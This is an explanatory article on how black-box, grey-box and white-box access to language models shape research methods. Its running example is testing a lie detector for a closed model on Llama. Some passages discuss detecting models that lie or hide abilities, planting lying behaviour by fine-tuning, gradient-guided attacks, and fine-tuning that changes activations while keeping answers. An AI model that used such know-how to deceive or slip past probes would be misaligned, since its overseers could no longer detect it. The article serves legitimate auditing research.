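# Testing black-box methods on open-weight models: when the results hold for closed models

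## Levels of access to a language model and what each lets a method do

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies sell the best-known ones (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini) as closed models, which stay on the provider's computers. Customers reach them only through an API, a programming interface that takes text in and sends text back. Other developers, including Meta, publish open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download, run and inspect. Researchers who want to find out whether a closed model lies, hides an ability or behaves in ways its developer never intended often test their methods on an open-weight model first.

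Suppose a team builds a lie detector for Claude. The team can see only Claude's text, so after a suspect answer the detector asks the model a fixed set of follow-up questions, and a small classifier turns the replies into a score. To test the detector, the team needs many answers that it knows to be lies, which it can easily produce with Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The detector does well on Llama. One reviewer objects that results from an 8-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about Claude. Another asks why the team used follow-up questions at all when it had the whole model on disk and could have examined its internals. Both objections depend on what a method can compute with a given kind of access, which is easier to determine than whether the objections are right.

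### What there is to see inside a model

A model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one question to the next. The Llama model above has eight billion of them. Activations are the numbers that the model computes at each layer from the weights and a particular input. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each layer outputs 4,096 activations for every token. A gradient is a derivative that measures how much a score, such as the probability of a yes, would change with a tiny change to each weight or each part of the input. Developers use gradients to train a model, and anyone who has the weights can still compute them afterwards.

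The last layer turns activations into probabilities. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper from Meta, write the step out as follows. Call the final vector of activations z, and give every token t in the vocabulary its own fixed vector u(t). The dot product z·u(t) is the token's logit, a raw score. Exponentiate all the logits, divide each by their sum, and the results are probabilities that add up to one. The log-probability of a token is therefore

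log P(t) = z·u(t) − C,

where C is the logarithm of that sum and has the same value for every token. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A user who sees only text sees the outcome of the draw and nothing of the odds.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies to AI the terms that software testers and security researchers have long used for how much of a system a tester can see. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as log-probabilities. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the freedom to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).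 The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets the evaluator run any computation on the model but not copy its weights, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and code that show how the developer built the system.

Grey-box access covers a wide range, and authors define its limits differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and as white-box only when the evaluator can also choose the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. This second classification suits closed models better, because a provider can run a fine-tuning job for a customer without showing them any weights or gradients.

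The black-box level of Charnock and colleagues includes the raw chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before it answers), versions of the model saved at various points of training, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the option to switch off the safety filters around the model. A company can grant all of this to an official evaluator before a release. An ordinary API key provides very little of it, so two evaluators can both report "black-box access" when they had quite different levels of access.

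### Openness, size and method

People who argue about tests like the one on Llama often conflate three properties that vary independently. A model is open or closed depending on what its developer published, and small or large depending on how many weights it has. A method is black-box or white-box depending on the access it uses, even if more is available.

The follow-up-question detector is a black-box method even when the team running it has the model's weights. Claude is a closed model, but Anthropic's staff can read its activations, and some people study it with white-box methods every day. A model's size can also limit access. Chlenski and colleagues worked with several open-weight Llama models of 70 billion parameters, but lacked the computing power to run them and queried them through hosting services instead. In practice, they had about the same access to those models as to GPT-4o.

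Once these properties are separated, it is clear that the two reviewers disagree with the team about different things. The openness of Llama 3.1-8B doesn't affect the detector, which receives text from it just as it would from Claude. The model's small size and another company's different training methods may matter a good deal, since a larger model might lie more smoothly or answer the follow-up questions more consistently. Having the weights on disk matters only for comparison, because it lets the team run a rival, white-box detector on the same lies, which it couldn't do with Claude.

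### Text alone: asking again and asking further

At its simplest, a black-box method repeats a question and counts the answers. It can also reword the question or translate it and check whether the answer changes. It can return to the same point in a conversation any number of times and continue with a different follow-up each time, which is how the lie detector gets its data. It can use a second model, called a judge model, to score the transcript. According to Casper and colleagues, black-box access also allows attacks with hand-written hostile prompts, automated searches that use only the outputs, and attacks developed on an open model and then tried on the closed one.

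Counting has a price, which a small example makes plain. Let the model, asked whether some statement is true, give "yes" a probability of 0.80 and "no" a probability of 0.20. An evaluator who sees only text asks n times and takes the share of yeses. The standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 20 answers, an estimated 0.8 probability of yes has a standard error of √(0.16/20), or 0.09, and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. That is too wide to distinguish a model that leans towards yes from one that is nearly certain to say it. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 requires 400 answers, because halving the error requires four times as many calls.

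The count also depends on temperature, a setting that divides every logit by a number before the model draws its token. At temperature 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities. At 0.5 the odds of yes against no rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and yes turns up 94 per cent of the time. At temperatures close to zero the model gives its most likely answer almost every time, so you can't tell from twenty identical replies how close the second most likely answer was. Experimenters often set the temperature to zero on open models to make runs reproducible. If they tune a detector on those runs, the spread of answers may be rather different when they apply it to a closed model that always samples at 1.

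### Log-probabilities: the same number in one call

An API that returns log-probabilities gives the values for both yes and no with the first reply. With probabilities of 0.80 for yes and 0.20 for no, the log-probabilities are −0.22 and −1.61, and their difference, 1.39, is the log-odds of yes against no. This takes one call and has no sampling error. On the same scale, 20 sampled answers leave a standard error of about 0.56, and 400 leave about 0.13. Charnock and colleagues list more accurate estimates of capabilities and tendencies among the benefits of grey-box access because the evaluator can read the distribution directly instead of estimating it from samples.

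The log-odds have another merit, which Chlenski and colleagues make the basis of their work. Because the constant C is the same for every token, it drops out of the subtraction:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = z·(u(yes) − u(no)).

The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities at the same position is the dot product of the model's last-layer activations and a fixed direction. An outsider who has both log-probabilities can therefore measure the model's activations exactly, but only at the last layer and along that one direction.

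Sampling and reading log-probabilities differ most for rare answers. If a model gives a damaging reply with probability 0.01, there is about an 82% chance that none of 20 samples will contain it. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can see it immediately, as a value of −4.61, if the API lists that token. APIs return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, and for any other token the evaluator learns only that its probability was below the last one listed.

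Many methods compare answers instead of estimating one. A common way to find which part of a prompt drives an answer is to delete one sentence at a time and record how far the log-odds move. Chlenski and colleagues did this on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with 3,270 prompts that contained 27,516 removable segments. One call for each full prompt and each shortened prompt comes to about 30,800 calls per model. An evaluator with access only to text would need more than 12 million calls to get a standard error of 0.02 on every probability, at the rate worked out above.

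Getting log-probabilities from a single call works best when the answer is one word from a short list. Even then, the probability may be split among separate tokens, such as "Yes", "yes" and " yes", and the evaluator has to add their probabilities. The log-probability of a free-form answer is the sum over its tokens, which mixes how sure the model is of the content with how predictable the wording is. No single token represents whether the model's answer is a lie, which is what the lie detector is meant to determine. Log-probabilities give the detector finer measurements of the replies to its follow-up questions, but its classifier must still learn how those replies relate to lying.

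Models that reason before they answer cause deeper trouble. The probability of a yes is then an average over all the chains of thought r that the model might have written:

P(yes) = Σ P(r) · P(yes | r).

When a model reasons before answering, the log-probability of the answer token gives only the probability of that answer after the one chain of thought sampled. Suppose four in five chains lead to a nearly certain yes and the rest to a nearly certain no. A single call will then show near-certainty in either yes or no, and estimating the overall probability of yes, about 0.80, takes many runs. Such models therefore need repeated sampling even if the provider returns log-probabilities. The 400-fold saving from using log-probabilities applies only to models that answer immediately.

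### Prefill and raw text completion

Prefill is text that the user places at the start of the model's reply, which the model must then continue. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the company's main API call, gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with the reply already begun up to an opening bracket. The next token is then almost certain to be the letter of an answer. This lets a program count the answers and, where log-probabilities are available, lets the evaluator read them at a known position.

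Besides keeping replies in a set format, prefill can help detect lies. An evaluator can start the model's reply with a false statement and check whether the model goes on to defend or retract it, or start the reply with an admission and measure how readily the model completes it. Prefill is a black-box technique because the evaluator sees none of the model's internals. But a provider can disable it separately, and a method that relies on it then fails on a model that still answers ordinary questions.

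Raw text completion is a further level of access. A chat model receives a conversation as one long string, with special markers at the start and end of each speaker's turn. Chat APIs add these markers automatically. Someone who runs an open-weight model writes the whole string, so they can leave out the markers and have the model continue a newspaper article, stop partway through the model's private reasoning and change a sentence, or have the model write the user's next message. They can also supply a finished text and get the probability the model assigns to each token, which is different from getting log-probabilities for text the model generated. Papers that test on open models often use these abilities in a line of code that nobody thinks of as special access.

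### Fine-tuning through an API

Some providers let a customer upload example prompts paired with the desired replies. The provider trains a private copy of the model on these examples and gives the customer a name to use when querying it. The copy behaves differently from the original, but it is still a black box because the customer never receives the new weights.

Charnock and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on custom data can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts do not, and so gives evaluators a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a test may lack the ability to pass it, or may have learned not to use that ability. If a few hundred training examples make it pass, it probably had the ability already. Fine-tuning also lets researchers plant a behaviour, such as lying about one topic, so that they can check an audit against a known answer.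 This would be a large gain for the lie detector, because the team could create known lies in a closed model and not only in Llama.

A hosted fine-tuning service lets the customer choose the training data, but the provider fixes the loss function and most of the other settings, and may reject data that looks harmful. The service will therefore sometimes refuse the data an evaluator needs to train a model to lie.

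### Probes, steering and gradients

With white-box access, the lie detector no longer needs follow-up questions. The team runs the model on a set of true answers and a set of lies, saves the activations at a middle layer, and trains a probe, which is a small classifier, on those activations. In the simplest version, a probe for Llama 3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 coefficients and a constant. It multiplies each activation by its coefficient, adds up the products and the constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Once trained, the probe can score each token as the model writes it, with hardly any extra computation.

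A probe finds a correlation, so researchers use steering to test whether the model uses what the probe found. They add a multiple of a vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs, and check whether the output changes as predicted. If adding the "lie" direction makes the model lie more and subtracting it makes the model lie less, the direction has some causal effect on lying. Steering isn't possible through an API that returns only text or log-probabilities. The closest alternative is to change the prompt, which changes many things in the model at once.

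From outside the model, the log-odds of 1.39 in the worked example are a single measurement, but a researcher with the weights can trace how they build up across the layers. In a transformer, the design these models use, each layer makes two additions to a running total, one from attention, which moves information between tokens, and one from a part that processes each token by itself. The final activations are therefore the starting value plus all the additions, or 65 terms for a model with 32 layers. Since the log-odds are a dot product with those activations after a rescaling step, Chlenski and colleagues can split the number into one share per term, or read off a provisional value at every depth and see at which layer it first turned positive.

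Gradients help mainly with search. A black-box attacker looking for a prompt that makes the model misbehave has to try changes and look at the results. With gradients, one calculation estimates the effect of changing any token in the prompt, so the attacker can focus on the most promising changes. For this reason, Casper and colleagues list greater efficiency among the advantages of white-box attacks. They also list attacks that disturb the activations directly and have no text equivalent. Fine-tuning with a custom loss function also requires gradients. Such a function could reward a model for keeping its answers while changing its activations.

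### What the providers expose in late 2026

The team with the lie detector has all of this access on Llama, but much less on a current closed model. It would have had more access to a closed model two years earlier.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: yes. GPT-5 family: generally refused, with the exceptions described below | None | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite: yes |
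| Prefill | Unconfirmed | Claude Fable 5.2: error. Some older models: yes | Unconfirmed |
| Temperature | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4: only with reasoning off, by a second-hand account | Claude Fable 5.1: 1.0 only. Claude Fable 5.2: leave unset | Unconfirmed |
| Visible reasoning | Setting for a summary | Summary only, off by default on newer models | Unconfirmed |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-4o, through Microsoft's Azure | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

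"Unconfirmed" marks a feature that may well exist and that an evaluator should check with the provider before building a method on it.

Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their experiments because neither gives end users any log-probabilities. Anthropic's API reference lists no parameter for requesting them, which supports the claim about Claude. The claim about GPT-5 is a little too broad. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tried several models got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, while others in the series returned an error message that reasoning models do not support them. A programmer's notes on a code change quote OpenAI's documentation as allowing temperature and log-probabilities on GPT-5.4 only when the reasoning effort is set to "none"; requests that use them with any other setting, on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.2,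 return an error. Forum posts and second-hand quotations are weak evidence about a product that changes every few weeks, but these are consistent with the controls being available when reasoning is off.

If that pattern holds for the newest models, the strongest of them are out of reach. Users cannot turn off reasoning on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, because OpenAI does not offer the setting "none" on either. OpenAI does offer it on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and its model guidance also lists it for GPT-6.1 Terra. An evaluator who needs a recent GPT model to answer without reasoning first would have to use one of these three.

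Anthropic has restricted access further. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, prefilling either model's reply returns an error, developers should leave out temperature and related sampling settings, and reasoning is always on. Cheaper models are also restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn in the 7 October entry that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5 if it uses prefill or sets a temperature. For the preceding large model, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature. This restriction limits methods less than the others do, because 1.0 is the only temperature at which the frequencies of sampled answers follow the model's own probabilities.

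Anthropic has gradually reduced how much of Claude's reasoning developers can see. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full chain of thought, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw text, that a different model writes the summary, and that newer models hide even the summary unless the developer asks for it. On several of these models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused. A detector that looks for signs of deception in a chain of thought can therefore use the full text from an open reasoning model, but only another model's paraphrase from Claude. OpenAI's position is less clear, but its API reference includes an option to generate a summary of the reasoning.

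According to Anthropic's migration guide, a program now gets an error on Claude Fable 5.2 if it alters an earlier message and then sends back the model's encrypted reasoning from a later turn. The lie detector is unaffected because it only adds questions at the end. A method that changes only the user's first message has to drop the reasoning that came after it.

Estimating probabilities by sampling is also expensive. Anthropic charges for reasoning tokens whether or not it shows them, and output tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 cost 40 dollars per million. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each yes or no, the 400 samples from the worked example use 200,000 tokens, so the probability for one question costs 8 dollars. A test set of a thousand questions would cost 8,000 dollars. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probabilities for all thousand questions take a thousand passes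 through a network that fits on a single graphics card.

Providers restrict access for several reasons, only some of which they have published. Charnock and colleagues describe a commercial reason, which is that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as its size, that its maker regards as a trade secret. Deeper access also helps people who want to defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic says it summarises the chain of thought for the purpose of "preventing misuse", but does not specify what kind. Speed is another reason. A reply starts sooner when the server does not have to send the reasoning first, and this is the main benefit Anthropic claims for omitting the summary. None of these reasons is specific to evaluators. A lie-detection team with an ordinary API key gets the interface that the provider designed for its customers, and its method has to work with that interface.

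## The case that black-box methods should not be judged on open-weight models

One of the two reviewers of the lie detector asked why the team had put follow-up questions to Llama when it could have examined the model's activations. The question rests on an argument that applies to any black-box method:

1. People need black-box methods because outsiders cannot see inside closed models.
2. Anyone with the hardware can see inside an open-weight model.
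3. On an open-weight model, therefore, nobody needs a black-box method, and its proper rivals are white-box methods.
4. If a black-box method does well on an open-weight model, that shows little about the closed models for which its authors designed it.
5. Researchers should therefore not judge black-box methods on open-weight models.

These steps are a reconstruction, since no paper or public peer review appears to make the whole argument, though parts of it are in print. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026), a preprint about a tool that warns when a coding assistant drifts away from its user's instructions, gives the first step as the reason for the tool: methods that read activations need the weights, which users of Claude and GPT-4 do not have. *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (Diao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applies the third step. It compares its black-box method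 with white-box ones on an open model because the weights were public, but leaves the white-box methods out on GPT-3, a closed model, because they could not be run there.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. But step 4 does not follow from step 3, because a test can be informative even if nobody would use the method on the model being tested. The argument seems stronger than it is because it combines three complaints. The first is that nobody needs the method on that model, since a team with Llama's weights could have trained a probe. The second is that the result is weak evidence about the closed target, because Claude may lie differently from Llama. The third is that the test may rely on things an API does not offer. The team may have used log-probabilities to choose its follow-up questions, written the raw prompt itself, or run a million queries for free. A study can have any one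 of these problems without the other two, and each has a different remedy.

### The example of Black-Box Tuning

An early method for language-model APIs is open to all three complaints. In *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) wanted to adapt large models such as GPT-3 to a task using only calls to the provider's API. One task was to decide whether a film review is favourable. They put "It was" and a blank after the review and compared the model's scores for "great" and "bad" in the blank. The method searches for a prompt that makes the answer more accurate when placed before the review.

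The search looks for lists of numbers rather than words. A language model first replaces each token with such a list, which has 1,024 numbers in RoBERTa-large, the open-weight model Sun and colleagues used in their experiments. A soft prompt consists of lists that are inserted directly and need not match any token in the vocabulary. A soft prompt of 50 lists has 51,200 numbers to choose. Someone who has gradients can train these numbers in the usual way, which is called prompt tuning. Without gradients, the only option is to guess, score the guess and guess again, which is not feasible with so many numbers.

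Earlier research had found that adapting a model to a task takes surprisingly few degrees of freedom, often a few hundred. Sun and colleagues therefore searched over a list z of only 500 numbers and expanded it into a full prompt p with a fixed random matrix A:

p = p₀ + Az,

where p₀ is a starting prompt made of randomly chosen tokens. An evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, draws 20 candidates for z from a bell-shaped distribution. One API call scores each candidate on all the training examples. The algorithm then moves the centre of the distribution towards the better candidates, adjusts its shape and draws again. A budget of 8,000 calls allows 400 rounds. The score is the cross-entropy, which is the negative log-probability of the correct word, averaged over the examples.

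The paper did include the white-box comparison that step 3 requires. Over seven tasks, with 16 labelled examples per class, Black-Box Tuning averaged 73.0 points, prompt tuning with gradients 63.5, and fine-tuning of the whole model 78.9. Black-Box Tuning, which uses no gradients, scored almost ten points higher than gradient training of the same kind of prompt. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient training overfitted the few examples.

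They also claim to surpass full fine-tuning, but this depends on another figure, 83.9. They got it by replacing the random starting prompt, on the three tasks that compare two sentences, with one pre-trained on MNLI, a public collection of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. This raised accuracy on one of the tasks from 46.6 to 83.8 per cent. The fine-tuned model had no MNLI pre-training, and when neither method has it, fine-tuning scores about six points higher. Diao and colleagues later ran Black-Box Tuning on eleven tasks, where it averaged 43.1, level with prompt tuning at 43.2 and well behind fine-tuning at 51.5. *CBP-Tuning* (2025) reports that the search was unstable and its task performance suboptimal.

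The choice of model is relevant to the complaint about weak evidence. Sun and colleagues chose RoBERTa-large partly because other researchers had already shown that a few hundred degrees of freedom were enough to adapt it. The method depends on this property, which nobody had established for GPT-3. They had a reason to hope GPT-3 would share it, since larger models generally need fewer degrees of freedom. But RoBERTa fills in blanks while GPT-3 continues text, and they left models that continue text for future work.

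Access was the worst problem. Black-Box Tuning assumes an API that accepts soft prompts and returns logits, but GPT-3's API accepted only text, as Diao and colleagues pointed out, so the method could not run on the model that had motivated it. *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization* (2024) notes the same restriction for ChatGPT and GPT-4. A follow-up, *BBTv2* (2022), kept the assumption and reported results on a par with full fine-tuning on some sentence-pair tasks without the pre-trained prompt. It is even further from what a real API allows, because it inserts soft prompts at every layer of the model, as *Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes. *Survival of the Most Influential Prompts* (2023) distinguishes both methods from those designed for what it calls the "strictly black-box" setting.

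Removing vectors from the method would not have been enough, because the search also relied on cross-entropy. When Sun and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with accuracy, the share of examples the model gets right, the search did significantly worse. If an API returns only words, accuracy is the only score available from a single call per example.

The number of queries matters too. The film-review task has 32 training sentences, so 8,000 calls process 256,000 sentences. Diao and colleagues put the price of GPT-3's largest version at $6 per 10,000 sentences of about 30 tokens. At that rate, with 50 tokens of prompt before each sentence, one search would have cost about $410. A run that stopped once accuracy levelled off took about ten minutes on the single graphics card that Sun and colleagues used.

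### What later prompt optimisers did instead

Diao and colleagues kept the guess-and-score approach but searched for tokens. Their prompt has 50 positions, each with its own probabilities over 100 words and phrases from the task's training texts. The algorithm draws several prompts from these probabilities, sends them to the model and compares their losses. It then raises the probabilities of the words in the better-than-average prompts and draws again. The resulting prompts are text but make no sense to a reader. One that helped GPT-3 judge whether sentences are grammatical begins "as time game second family group".

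Any text API accepts such a prompt, so Diao and colleagues could run the same search on an open model and on four sizes of GPT-3. These are the average scores over eleven tasks:

| | RoBERTa-large (open) | GPT-3 Ada | GPT-3 Babbage | GPT-3 Curie | GPT-3 Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 36.4 | 28.0 | 35.6 | 38.1 | 44.0 |
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 39.2 | 32.2 | 38.1 | 41.6 | 49.8 |
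| Prompt found by the search | 45.8 | 36.4 | 43.0 | 44.8 | 55.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 57.2 |

The three prompting methods rank in the same order on all five models, but the gap between the search and fine-tuning carries over less well. Fine-tuning leads by 5.7 points on RoBERTa-large and by at most 2.2 on GPT-3, and on Babbage the search beats it. A researcher who had tested only on the open model would have picked the right prompting method but underrated it against fine-tuning. This is one experiment on models from 2019 and 2020, and the fine-tuning figures are not strictly comparable because OpenAI's service did the fine-tuning on GPT-3. Still, it suggests that the open model was informative about some questions and misleading about others, which step 4 does not account for.

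It also shows that black-box methods on a closed model should be compared with the fine-tuning its provider sells. No white-box methods were available for GPT-3, but OpenAI sold fine-tuning. On Davinci, fine-tuning scored 2.2 points higher than the search but cost $423, while the search cost $162.

The search still needs more than the model's text output, because computing the cross-entropy requires the probability of each label. *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization* objects that two other prompt-search methods rely on output probabilities, which ChatGPT's API did not provide. So a method can pass a test on one closed model and still depend on access that another lacks.

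Most later optimisers need only text and a score. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) describes two families. Methods such as APE and OPRO propose many prompts, test each on held-out examples and keep the best. Others, such as ProTeGi, write criticism of a prompt's failures and use it to revise the prompt. *ExecTune* (2026) also reviews methods such as GEPA, in which a language model evaluates and improves prompts in a feedback loop.

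Some methods still search over vectors. *ACING* (2024) feeds a vector, the soft prompt, into an open model, which writes an instruction in ordinary language. The closed model receives that instruction, and the resulting score guides the next change to the vector. The open model is part of the method, not a stand-in for the target, so the researcher's access to it is not a flaw in the test.

### A published case for choosing open models

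The nearest published position comes from federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, each train a shared model on their own data and send only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. Agrawal, Mertel and Mayer (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on adapting language models through federated learning should focus on open models, and criticise the growing use of black-box methods.

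One example is a method called Fed-BBPT. Each participant trains a small model that generates prompts, sends those prompts together with its own data to a closed model's API, and adjusts the generator according to the loss. A server then merges the generators. Every query sends raw records to the API's provider, which is the kind of sharing federated learning is meant to prevent.

Agrawal and colleagues rate how much each kind of closedness harms the aims of federated learning. In their ratings, closed weights or an undisclosed architecture severely harms both privacy and autonomy, meaning participants' control over their own training. A restrictive licence severely harms autonomy but not privacy. Unpublished pre-training data harms neither, because participants can adapt a model without knowing what its developer trained it on. They also argue that open weights make adaptation more efficient,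 because gradients can directly optimise soft prompts and other adjustments, whereas natural language is an ambiguous way to steer a model.

They also answer two arguments for closed models. The first is that an API is cheaper, and they reply that participants in federated learning have to maintain their own computers anyway. This is convincing for large institutions, the participants they mainly have in mind. The second is that closed models perform better, and they cite studies in which open models did as well or better after adaptation. This can't settle the matter in general, because performance depends on the task and on which models are current.

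All this supports a version of step 3, that people who are free to choose an open model often should, and should then use its weights. It gives little support to step 5. The privacy objection is about sending data to someone else's server, and a black-box method that runs on a hospital's own copy of an open model sends nothing out. More importantly, Agrawal and colleagues discuss which model to adopt. Someone who wants to know whether Claude lies can't switch to Llama, because that would change the question.

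### Withholding access on purpose

Some people object that nobody needs a black-box method on an open model. The main reply is that the experiment measures how well the method works when it gets only what a closed model's API would return, even though the experimenter has the weights. Pilots practise flying on instruments in a similar way, by wearing a hood in clear weather that blocks their view of the horizon. The practice still has value even though they could take the hood off.

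In *Adapting in the Dark*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran such a simulation with image classifiers. Their method, BETA, helps a classifier recognise blurred or noisy pictures without labelled examples. It adds a learned pattern to each picture and uses a small local model to work out which pattern would help. For most experiments they treated an open image model, ViT-B/16, as a black box. BETA raised its accuracy on damaged pictures from 55.5 to 62.6 per cent. They also listed four white-box methods "for reference". BETA beat two of them and lost to the other two, the better of which reached 65.8 per cent.

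Used this way, a white-box result shows how much performance is lost without white-box access, about three percentage points here. A black-box method can be useful without beating that result, because the white-box method cannot run on the closed target. Zhang and colleagues then tried BETA on Clarifai's commercial image-recognition API. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points for 40 cents of API calls, while a gradient-free search cost more than $100 for a comparable gain.

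Some people also have reasons to use a black-box method on an open model. Sun and colleagues observed in 2022 that many users could not afford to run large models even when the weights were available, and this was true of the Meta team that queried its 70-billion-parameter Llamas through hosting services. For people who can run the model, a black-box method may save memory but not time. On film reviews, Black-Box Tuning needed 3.0 gigabytes of memory on the machine that held the model, compared with 7.3 for fine-tuning, and both took about ten minutes. On news articles, Black-Box Tuning took 21 minutes and fine-tuning took 13.

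Portability is often a better reason. Anyone can paste a text prompt into another model, but a soft prompt works only on the model it was optimized for. Wang tested the same drift warnings on six models from five companies, including the open-weight DeepSeek v3.2. The warnings made the models significantly less prone to fabrication but had no significant overall effect on the other three behaviours Wang measured. A method that works across models is valuable to a team that switches models every few months, even if a probe would do better on one of them.

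The complaint that nobody needs black-box methods on open models is therefore not a good reason to avoid testing them there. It is a valid objection to a paper that recommends using a black-box method on open models without comparing it with white-box methods or showing that it is cheaper or more portable.

Simulating black-box access on an open-weight model does not answer the objection that the results are weak evidence about closed models. Hiding Llama's activations makes its interface resemble Claude's but does not change its size, training or behavior, so it may still be the wrong model to test. The objection is a matter of degree, since the ranking of the prompting methods carried over from RoBERTa-large to GPT-3 but the size of their gap to fine-tuning did not. Testing on the closed model itself, as was done with Clarifai's API, addresses the objection directly.

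The complaint about borrowed access also still holds, because a researcher with open weights can easily use information that a closed model would not provide. Zhang and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box, yet it includes a probability for every class, which Claude's API would not return. They also used the open model's gradients to study how much weight BETA should give to the local model's predictions, and found a best range of about 0.3 to 0.5. That analysis helps to explain why the method works, but an experimenter who uses it to set the weight has tuned the method with information that no customer of Clarifai could get. Unlike doubts about whether Llama resembles Claude, this fault can be found before running any experiment. A researcher can list every input and output the method uses, including those used in tuning, and compare the list with the target's API documentation,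 a check that Black-Box Tuning would have failed on its first input.

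## The case for testing on open-weight models

Other people can check results from open-weight models. That is a better defence of testing on them than low cost and speed, which motivate many researchers but won't satisfy a reviewer who wants to know about Claude. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that many scientific claims about closed models depend on assumptions that nobody outside the company can verify. They consider claims meant to hold beyond a single run, about how well a model does a task, whether it does better than another model, and why. They define a closed model as a whole system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Their example is ChatGPT in a browser, but they find that API access usually leaves the same problems.

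### Versions that change or disappear

Test results for a model stay informative only while the model stays the same. A model can change while keeping its name, which Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning problem. When they wrote, the name GPT-4o covered three dated versions, and the default could change with each release. In one of their examples, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI no longer offers either of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can rerun the test on them.

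Suppose the lie-detection team reports that its detector catches 85 per cent of Claude's lies, and a reader who tries it a year later gets 60 per cent. The reader can't tell whether the team made a mistake or Anthropic changed the model. With Llama, the reader can download the same weights and repeat the experiment. Hardware and software can still alter the outputs, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report both, publish their code and keep a copy of the weights.

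### Behaviour that may not come from the model

A chat product may combine a language model with a system prompt (instructions the provider places before the user's text), filters, web search, other tools and a hidden reasoning step. An outsider sees only what the whole system does and can't tell which part is responsible. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit-assignment problem. For example, a model connected to a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, so someone who sees only the correct sum may wrongly conclude that the model did the arithmetic itself.

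The software that serves the model can mislead researchers in the same way. In the experiments for *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro at first took identical steps in more than 99 per cent of repeated runs, although a temperature of 0.7 should have produced some variety. The API endpoint caused this apparent consistency because it did not fully apply the temperature unless the user also set top_p, a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens, below 1. Once this was set, the model took an average of 3.2 different sequences of steps per question.

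### Information that providers withhold

Some tests need the probability of a text that the model did not write. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a woman who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model whose text fits the physical world should give the unusual but possible "leaves" a higher probability than the impossible "water". The model's own continuation may well use neither word, and then it doesn't show which of the two is more probable under the model.

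Grammar tests have the same difficulty. They usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ in one detail, only one of which is grammatical. Showing the model both sentences and asking which is correct also tests whether it can answer questions about language. Earlier research suggests that larger and more heavily fine-tuned models have an advantage at this. Closed models are often both, so the substitute test may overstate their lead over open ones. Michaelov and colleagues call this the information restriction problem. They know of no closed model since the original GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that gives the probability of any token the user chooses.

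### What a closed model can still show

Michaelov and colleagues summarise which research goals each kind of model can serve:

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate solutions that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, after dealing with versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, after dealing with versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
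| Explaining a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, after dealing with all three problems | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its internals | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

If a closed model does a task once, that shows some system can do it, whatever the system's components were and even if that version is no longer available. Researchers can also use the model's performance as a rough upper baseline for open models. A mathematical proof found with a closed model's help can be trusted too, because a mathematician can check the proof itself.

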